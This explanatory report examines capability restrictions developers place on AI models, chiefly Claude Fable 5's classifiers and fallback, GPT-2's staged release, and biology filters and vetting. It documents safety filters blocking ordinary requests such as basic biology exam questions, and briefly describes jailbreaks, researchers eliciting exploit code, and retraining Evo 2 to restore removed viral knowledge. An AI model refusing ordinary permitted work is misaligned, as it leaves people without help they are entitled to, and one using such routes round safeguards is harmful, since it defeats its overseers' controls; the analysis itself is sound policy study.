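# Capability restrictions that AI developers impose on their own models, and their effects on others

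## What a capability restriction is, and why developers impose one

A capability restriction is a limit that a developer sets on what its model can or will do, or on who may use a given ability. Much of what developers decide about their models' public behavior is a matter of tone or product design, but sometimes they withhold something a model does well. For example, a chatbot that can answer advanced virology questions refuses them even from a virologist, or a company trains a model that finds software flaws and gives access only to a few security teams. A restriction is unilateral when one developer decides on it alone, without a legal duty or an agreement with other developers.

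In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was restricted first by its developer and then by the state. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released it on 9 June with filters designed and tuned by the company's own judgement, which made them a unilateral restriction. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5, which obliged Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody until the government relented at the end of the month. In the same post Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. If several firms agreed to tie restrictions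 to such a scale, those restrictions would no longer be unilateral.

It is not always clear whether a developer chose a restriction freely. Anthropic trained a stricter filter while Fable 5 was off the market, but it worked closely with the government to do so, which makes the filter hard to call the free choice of one firm.

Developers also limit use without changing what a model can do. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the terms themselves don't stop Claude from answering. Prices exclude people who can't afford a product, and rationing limits access when computing capacity is short, regardless of what people intend to do with the product.

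### Where a developer can apply the limit

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that each component of an AI system can be more or less open, although public debate tends to sort models into open and closed. These components include the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) and control over the system's operation. A developer can similarly impose a restriction through almost any of these components, and the choice largely determines who finds out about the restriction and how hard it is to undo.

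A developer can restrict a model as early as the selection of training data, for example by leaving out papers on dangerous pathogens so that the model never learns what is in them. Unless the developer tells them, users cannot distinguish a deliberate gap in the model's knowledge from an accidental one. To reverse the restriction, the developer has to train the model further on the missing material. Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A model with web search can also look up some of what it never learned.

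Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, and the user usually sees an open refusal. The model keeps the underlying knowledge and ability, which is why jailbreaks work. Developers themselves keep versions without this training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the models' tests, risks and safeguards, describes running some of its weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to reverse the refusal training by training the model further.

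A developer can also leave the main training alone and change the model's instructions or internal workings while it runs. Such limits are about as easy to remove as to add. The simplest tool is the system prompt. When Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the prompt in its own app, and left the change in training for future releases. More intrusive tools include steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and small add-on sets of weights. Users may notice nothing. Anthropic's first design for limiting help with AI development relied on these methods, according to wording quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company dropped that design within days.

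Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that scan requests or answers and flag those in a restricted area. The developer can retune them without changing the model, and decides whether to tell users when something is flagged. Classifiers only restrict people who use the model through the developer's servers, because someone running downloaded weights can leave them out.

Under verified access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose and then lifts some restrictions for that user. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards to partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defenders of critical software. It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Users who fail to qualify notice the restrictions most. A developer can grant or withdraw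 access one account at a time, or keep it limited for a long time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when the successor models came out in September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

Last, a developer can keep the whole model from the public. Unless it announces the model, only its staff know what is being withheld. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company put a model of that tier on general sale in June. Ending such a restriction takes a decision and some preparation, but imposing one after release can be impossible, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

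### How Claude Fable 5's classifiers work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with classifiers that detect requests on four subjects: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model; and work that would speed up the building of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of the day. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. This handover is called a fallback. It protects against misuse only because the substitute is weaker. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Anthropic's own measurements, Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 when no classifier flags a request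 and much like Opus 4.8 when one does.

Businesses that build products on Fable 5 use it through a programming interface, where the default is harsher. The interface returns a refusal with a category label and no answer, unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the technical guide for these customers, lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. The model itself can also decline a request. The interface marks both kinds of response as refusals, and Anthropic directs customers to the category label to see which classifier blocked them.

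After one fallback, the interface can skip Fable and send the rest of a conversation to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic bills customers for biology, AI-development and reasoning refusals even when they have received no output, to make large-scale probing expensive. It does not bill for cyber refusals that come before any output. The company says it charges where it measures few false positives (legitimate requests flagged by mistake), which suggests that the cyber classifier still makes more of them.

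Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average across all users. Because Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most biology and chemistry requests, a molecular biologist would have encountered fallbacks much more often than a novelist.

Anthropic made the restriction broad deliberately. The company says it sets its cyber classifiers to fire on a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. A user who finds a minor way past the classifier then tends to land within the margin and gains little. Similar caution in biology soon affected a harmless question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" on the day after launch triggered a downgrade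 to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal reply by the time the article came out.

Classifiers appeal to developers largely because they can be tightened or loosened this quickly. Anthropic trained a stricter cyber filter in less than three weeks during the June suspension, though it flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. In September the company loosened its restrictions somewhat with Fable 5.1, which allows some searching for software vulnerabilities, according to the model's system card.

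### Reasons, stated and suspected

Restrictions annoy customers and take up skilled people's time, so a developer needs a reason to impose them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

Anthropic says it restricts its models mainly to prevent misuse. It argues that its strongest models could give attackers "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that they could not have got from a search engine or another source. Preventing this is difficult because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use: it can be used for protective or scientific work as well as to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps in designing gene therapies, but it could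 also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Developers less often cite legal liability and reputation as reasons for a restriction. Anthropic mentions neither in the launch post. But a company that has published its own finding that its model can help attackers has an obvious interest in being able to show a court or a newspaper that it took precautions. A restriction can also improve a developer's reputation, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, and the developer may not mind that impression.

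The remaining motives concern other developers. A firm may want to protect trade secrets, to slow its rivals, or to slow the whole field because it thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. The last aim is at least arguably public-spirited, but in practice these motives are very hard to tell apart. For example, Anthropic's stated worry behind its classifier against distillation is that copies of Fable's abilities could spread without appropriate safeguards, and it refers to earlier large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Even if that worry is entirely sincere, the classifier also protects Anthropic's investment and hinders competitors, so a firm that cared only about its market share would want the same classifier.

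Anthropic's descriptions of its limit on AI-development work show how the reasons for a restriction can overlap. In the system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about accelerating the overall pace of AI development but remains uncertain how severe that risk is. In its guide for business customers, it describes the matching category as help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Both descriptions can be true. Understanding AI interpreted the original announcement as a worry about rivals, especially in China.

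Developers can block the same requests for different reasons, and exemptions can help show which reason applies. A developer worried only about misuse should be willing to exempt people it has vetted, and Anthropic plans to do this for security professionals and biologists. A developer worried about competition would not exempt a careful rival, but neither would one that wanted to slow the field, so refusing a rival doesn't distinguish between those two motives.

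A developer may block an ability that is already available elsewhere. The June suspension began after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including much weaker ones and a Kimi model from another developer, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, blocking the ability in Fable took very little away from attackers. Anthropic blocked it anyway, partly for the safety margin but probably more because it wanted to get the model back on sale.

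### Who feels the effects

Ordinary users mostly experience a restriction as an occasional weaker answer, or a puzzling one if their question merely sounds scientific. Business customers also gave up some privacy, because Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

Specialists lose more, because the restricted subject is their job. Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. This is the company's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, the biologists whom Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 lost a great deal. They could also switch to another model that would do the same work, which is called substitution. How often this happens strongly affects whether a restriction prevents anything.

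Rival developers are sometimes the people a restriction targets and sometimes the ones who pick up the customers it drives away.

Capability restrictions can make it hard for outside evaluators to know what they have measured. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, by four points. Opus 4.8 itself came second, so the top score could combine the work of both models. Testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets evaluators choose such a fallback. Leaving it off avoids mixing models, but flagged questions are then refused, and a low score may reflect the classifier more than the model's ability. To measure the underlying ability, evaluators need Mythos 5, which they can use only with Anthropic's permission.

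Restrictions also affect people who never use the model. A hospital patient is safer if a restriction stops an attack on the hospital's computers, but worse off if it delays the research behind a treatment. In either case, the patient gets no notice about a fallback, and the developer has no routine way to find out which happened.

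## GPT-2: a text generator released in stages in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version from the public. No law or agreement required this, and AI researchers usually shared the models they trained.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that about half of the model's samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but that it could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

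OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news and phishing emails. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images and videos of people doing things they never did, were already attracting attention. IEEE Spectrum reported that OpenAI's researchers feared a text equivalent.

OpenAI held back the full model's weights, training data and training code, but published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations could publish an equivalent at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. Given this modest aim, it would be unfair to judge the restriction as if OpenAI had promised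 to keep the technology out of circulation for good.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI had no public schedule for releasing GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it settled on a staged release, with plans to publish increasingly large versions with pauses between them. OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the pauses were for weighing risks and benefits as the models grew.

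| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection model |

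OpenAI's early posts list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but these are the same models. The date of the last stage comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

OpenAI based each release decision partly on what others could already do. In May it judged that many groups could train something like the 355-million-parameter model, so withholding it would achieve little. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and the restriction was protecting very little. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

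### Testing the withheld model

In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with outside partners in AI and security, and by August it had arrangements with four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had retrained the model on specialised text.

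In early Cornell results, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% figure measures a human and a model working together. In the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

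In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The scores also suggest that most of the gain in credibility had come with the 774-million version, which was already published in August. If credibility was the danger, withholding the full model after that held back only the smaller part of the gain.

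OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, well below the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would probably need. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts on a website, while one with an error rate of 0.01% would flag 100. Retraining GPT-2 on new material made its output harder to detect. OpenAI published the detector with the final model so that others could study it, but conceded that this would also help people evade detection.

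The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not directly see how people used the published versions, because they ran them on their own computers.

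### The students who rebuilt it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first to announce a copy of the full model. In June 2019 he described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. It had taken him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Through a research programme, Google lent him the costly computing power for a training run of about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He then decided against it, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

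In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again provided the computing. On most of the standard texts they tried, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's.

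The two students who copied GPT-2 gave two main reasons for publishing their model. The first was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had just copied it with no experience in language modelling. They perhaps overstated their case a little, because they had an easier job starting from the code of Grover, a similar model by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. But that code was available to everyone else too. The second reason was that the best tools for spotting machine-written text were themselves large language models, so researchers needed access to one. OpenAI gave much the same reason in November, when it said it was releasing the full model to make its output easier to detect.

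Gokaslan and colleagues had also tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions. OpenAI reported talking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and said it was often unclear whom to contact in other organisations.

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so researchers used the students' version, OpenWebText, and continued to use it after the dispute had ended. In February 2023 it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, with roughly 1.2 million downloads that month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook used OpenWebText in developing a language model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI built the GPT-2 detector that accompanied the final release on RoBERTa, so the detector relied partly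 on a copy of the data OpenAI had withheld.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

The reaction among academics who worked on language was mostly hostile. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to attract press attention. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, AI researcher Mark Riedl said the decision benefited OpenAI in every way, because withholding good work made it look more important and stopped others from checking it, and Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility.

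The complaint about reproducibility seems the stronger of the two. OpenAI said it had chosen the published samples by hand, but in February nobody outside OpenAI could run the full model to see how typical they were. The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle, because OpenAI could have published the same post whether it was sincere or cynical. It did get attention, and some of the coverage went well beyond what it had claimed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought.

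Some people defended the decision on its merits. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without ruining public life. The essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a defence that hardly depended on how dangerous GPT-2 was. He told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever built artificial general intelligence, it would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. On this view, a false alarm over GPT-2 would be acceptable, like a fire drill. But OpenAI presented its concern about misuse as real rather than as a drill, and an audience that decided the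 concern was exaggerated might discount the next warning.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover adopted staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, citing the sizes of the models already public. In August, OpenAI reported that still nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, although several groups had the means. So for about six months, the restriction held mostly because others chose to go along with it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but doubted that it had deserved so much fanfare.

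### What the lack of misuse can prove

OpenAI's finding of little misuse could have two explanations. GPT-2 may never have been much use to propagandists, in which case the delay was needless, or the delay may have given researchers time to prepare and persuaded other developers to hold back. Telling which is right would require a comparison with a similar model that its developers released in full on the first day.

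The closest thing to such a test began in August, when the Brown students put their copy online. By November, OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. This somewhat supports the critics, but the period was short and a competent propagandist would try not to be noticed. The partners' research is a clearer benefit of the staged release, though it isn't obvious that the partners needed the public to wait while they did it.

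In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back with some embarrassment on his "naive earnestness" and the very confident claims he and his colleagues had made. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, Clark borrowed a lesson from financial traders that a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported OpenAI's original advice that governments should monitor AI's effects more systematically.

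By then the restriction had lost most of its effect. Willison noted that anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. The version OpenAI had withheld was more than twelve times larger and would have cost more to train, but far larger models were freely available.

### From a file to a service

OpenAI assessed GPT-2's risk itself and chose which outsiders could examine the withheld model. Anthropic did both in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and two of its founders, Clark and Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement. Examiners chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. Quick replication also recurs in later cases. With GPT-2, an undergraduate using borrowed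 computers was about four months behind OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-2 as files that anyone could download. It could decide how large a version to publish and when, but it had to give spammers and linguists the same model, and it couldn't take the model back from either. Developers now serve most of their strongest models over a network, so they can vary access from user to user and withdraw it later.

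Staged release only works while the unreleased weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

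## Biology: refusing dangerous questions and turning away scientists

Developers who serve a model over a network can block one subject without restricting others, and biology is among the subjects they have blocked most heavily.

Biology is hard to filter because people who fight a disease often do the same work as someone who wants to spread it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A safety classifier has little to judge by except the text it reads. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can type the same question, and a competent attacker will try to sound like a researcher.

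For years developers mostly dealt with dangerous biology questions by refusing to answer them for anyone. Many chatbots won't say which mutations make Covid spread more easily, according to a TIME article that Vesti.bg carried in Bulgarian. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told the magazine that such refusals frustrated researchers but that he thought they were right.

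### From a narrow filter to a very broad one

Anthropic meant its first strong biology filter to be narrow. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in its own scale of safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need this tier, though it hadn't established that it was. Anthropic (2025) described the limits on the model's answers as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic also paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round all of a model's safeguards at once. One researcher found one and received $25,000.

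OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate software. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, which in OpenAI's safety framework means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so and was applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

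Both companies were restricting their models because of a danger they couldn't rule out. A narrow restriction of this kind is easy to defend, because few people lose anything if the fear turns out to be wrong. The losses became much larger in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model.

Anthropic says it expected this to frustrate biologists. By its account, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company didn't yet have a classifier that could separate the dangerous tasks from the rest. Building one would have meant holding the whole model back for weeks or months. Anthropic instead released Fable 5 with a crude filter and refined it afterwards, which let other users, such as programmers, have the model sooner but in effect gave biologists a worse one.

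### "Tell me about mitochondria"

Users began complaining almost at once. One posted a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told the Journal that the model refused everything he typed, including "hello". He suspected that the biology in his chat history was triggering the filter. He was most troubled "that one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask". Anthropic replied that it had initially needed to block most queries tied to biology work and that it was working to reduce the obstruction.

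*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published online, gives a rough idea of how often this happened, which screenshots can't show. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's classifier blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
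|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore an energy store in muscle after hard exercise. Surprisingly, Fable 5 failed to answer more questions in school biology than in virology, though with 15 questions per subject that difference could be chance. It failed to answer 72% of the questions in the four life-science and chemistry subjects but answered all of those in the other four, which is unlikely to be chance. In the programming tool used for the test, a blocked question produced an error message rather than an answer from a weaker model, and such an error can halt a longer automated job.

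These rates come from exam questions run through one configuration of the filter, so they are weak evidence of what a typical user experienced. They are consistent with Anthropic's own description of the filter.

On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained classifier. It had rewritten the rules that teach the classifier what to block, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the figure but applied it only to flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the update cut the blocks in the MMLU test by the same proportion, about one life-science question in nine would still be blocked.

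The August change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept that limit.

### Why an accurate filter still stops mostly honest people

Even a much better classifier would flag far more scientists than attackers, because there are so many more scientists. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 biology sessions with a model are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

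The filter stops 99 malicious sessions and misses one. It also interrupts 2% of the 999,900 legitimate sessions, or about 20,000. A flagged session chosen at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of being malicious.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most of the 20,000 users get a weaker answer and carry on. If one of the 99 would otherwise have led to an epidemic, the inconvenience was obviously justified. But some of the malicious users who were stopped would have failed anyway or found the same help elsewhere.

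A developer can reduce false positives by making the filter more precise. An 85% cut would bring the 20,000 down to 3,000. But the remaining 3,000 would probably include many professionals, whose questions resemble an attacker's, and retraining cannot separate two identical questions.

Verified access brings in information that the question doesn't contain, namely who the user is and what the work is for. Suppose that vetted scientists account for three-quarters of the wrongly flagged sessions. Exempting them leaves about 5,000 false positives. If the vetting is perfect, the filter still stops 99 attackers. If it isn't, the result looks different:

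| Illustrative arrangement | Malicious sessions stopped | Malicious sessions missed | Legitimate sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for everybody, 2% false positives | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 |
| Filter for everybody, 0.3% false positives | 99 | 1 | about 3,000 |
| 2% filter, vetted users exempt, perfect vetting | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 |
| The same, but 5 malicious sessions come from vetted accounts | about 94 | about 6 | about 5,000 |

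In the last case, verified access spares 15,000 honest sessions and lets through five additional malicious ones. Those five could be unusually dangerous, because anyone able to fool the vetting probably has an institution, credentials and a laboratory. So a developer has good reason to vet strictly, but strict vetting tends to exclude honest people who have trouble proving who they are.

### Who counts as a scientist

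In April 2026, before Fable 5 came out, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in biology, drug discovery and medical research, and offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment where only approved staff could use it. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers.

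OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind beat its general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. Scientists without access therefore missed some benefit, but they could do about as well or better with the general model on the other five tasks. GPT-Rosalind's advantage looked larger in a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on predicting what unpublished RNA sequences would do. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts, though the best of ten attempts overstates how well any model typically performs.

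TIME found it unclear why OpenAI had restricted this particular model. According to Vesti.bg, an OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that vetting let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

The conditions suit a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department better than a four-person laboratory. At first they also favoured Americans. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, which raises a question of fairness to scientists elsewhere. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, almost five months after the launch. Its help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, now lists customers on Business as well as Enterprise agreements, and says that a subscription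 alone doesn't bring access. OpenAI runs a separate vetted tier for organisations that want to use its general models for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

Anthropic was slower to give biologists access. HLTH (2026) reported that only selected biology researchers could use the less restricted Mythos 5 when Fable 5 launched. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program set up with the US government, so it no longer made decisions about this part of the restriction alone. The successor, Mythos 5.1, was at first available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign ones. Life scientists could apply for the next version through the programme, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

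Through the summer, most academic biologists could not in practice use Anthropic's best model for biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered research projects up to $50,000 in free credits, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on the weaker Opus models.

Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. If an independent group finds similar results, a team limited to weaker models is losing a lot of laboratory time. But the gap may be closing. On a protein-design test listed on the Mythos 5.2 page, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, against 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Once the substitute model is this good at biology,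 passing requests to it protects no one unless it also has strong filters.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. It has built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, announced plans to run drug programmes and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to Reuters reporting in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. There is no sign that Anthropic restricted Fable 5 to get ahead of drug companies, and it has repeatedly said it wants to widen access. Still, its own scientists can use the full model, while it decides which outside scientists can.

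### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls the servers. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, wanted anyone to be able to download Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, so it restricted the training data. It left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi (Brixi et al., 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

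The team then tested how the exclusion had affected the model. Evo 2 was much worse at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. It predicted the effects of mutations well for proteins from bacteria and humans, but its scores for proteins from human viruses were essentially unrelated to the laboratory results. The exclusion succeeded as a safety measure, but it also made the model close to useless for a virologist who wanted to know which mutations might weaken a vaccine, and no verification programme could restore the missing knowledge.

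Excluding viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, because further training can restore some of the missing capability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on these viruses. Afterwards it predicted related viral sequences better, including ones it hadn't seen. It also gained some ability to pick out variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity, though this result was weak, with a score of about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

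Anyone doing this currently needs data, computing power and some skill in machine learning. General AI systems may reduce the skill required. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, warns that such systems may increasingly help users re-create abilities that a developer removed from a biological tool. If so, the protection from leaving data out of a biological tool depends partly on the filters of general AI systems.

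### Novices at the bench and experts with a budget

These restrictions are worth their drawbacks only if the models are actually dangerous. The best direct test so far was fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. Half of them, chosen at random, could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

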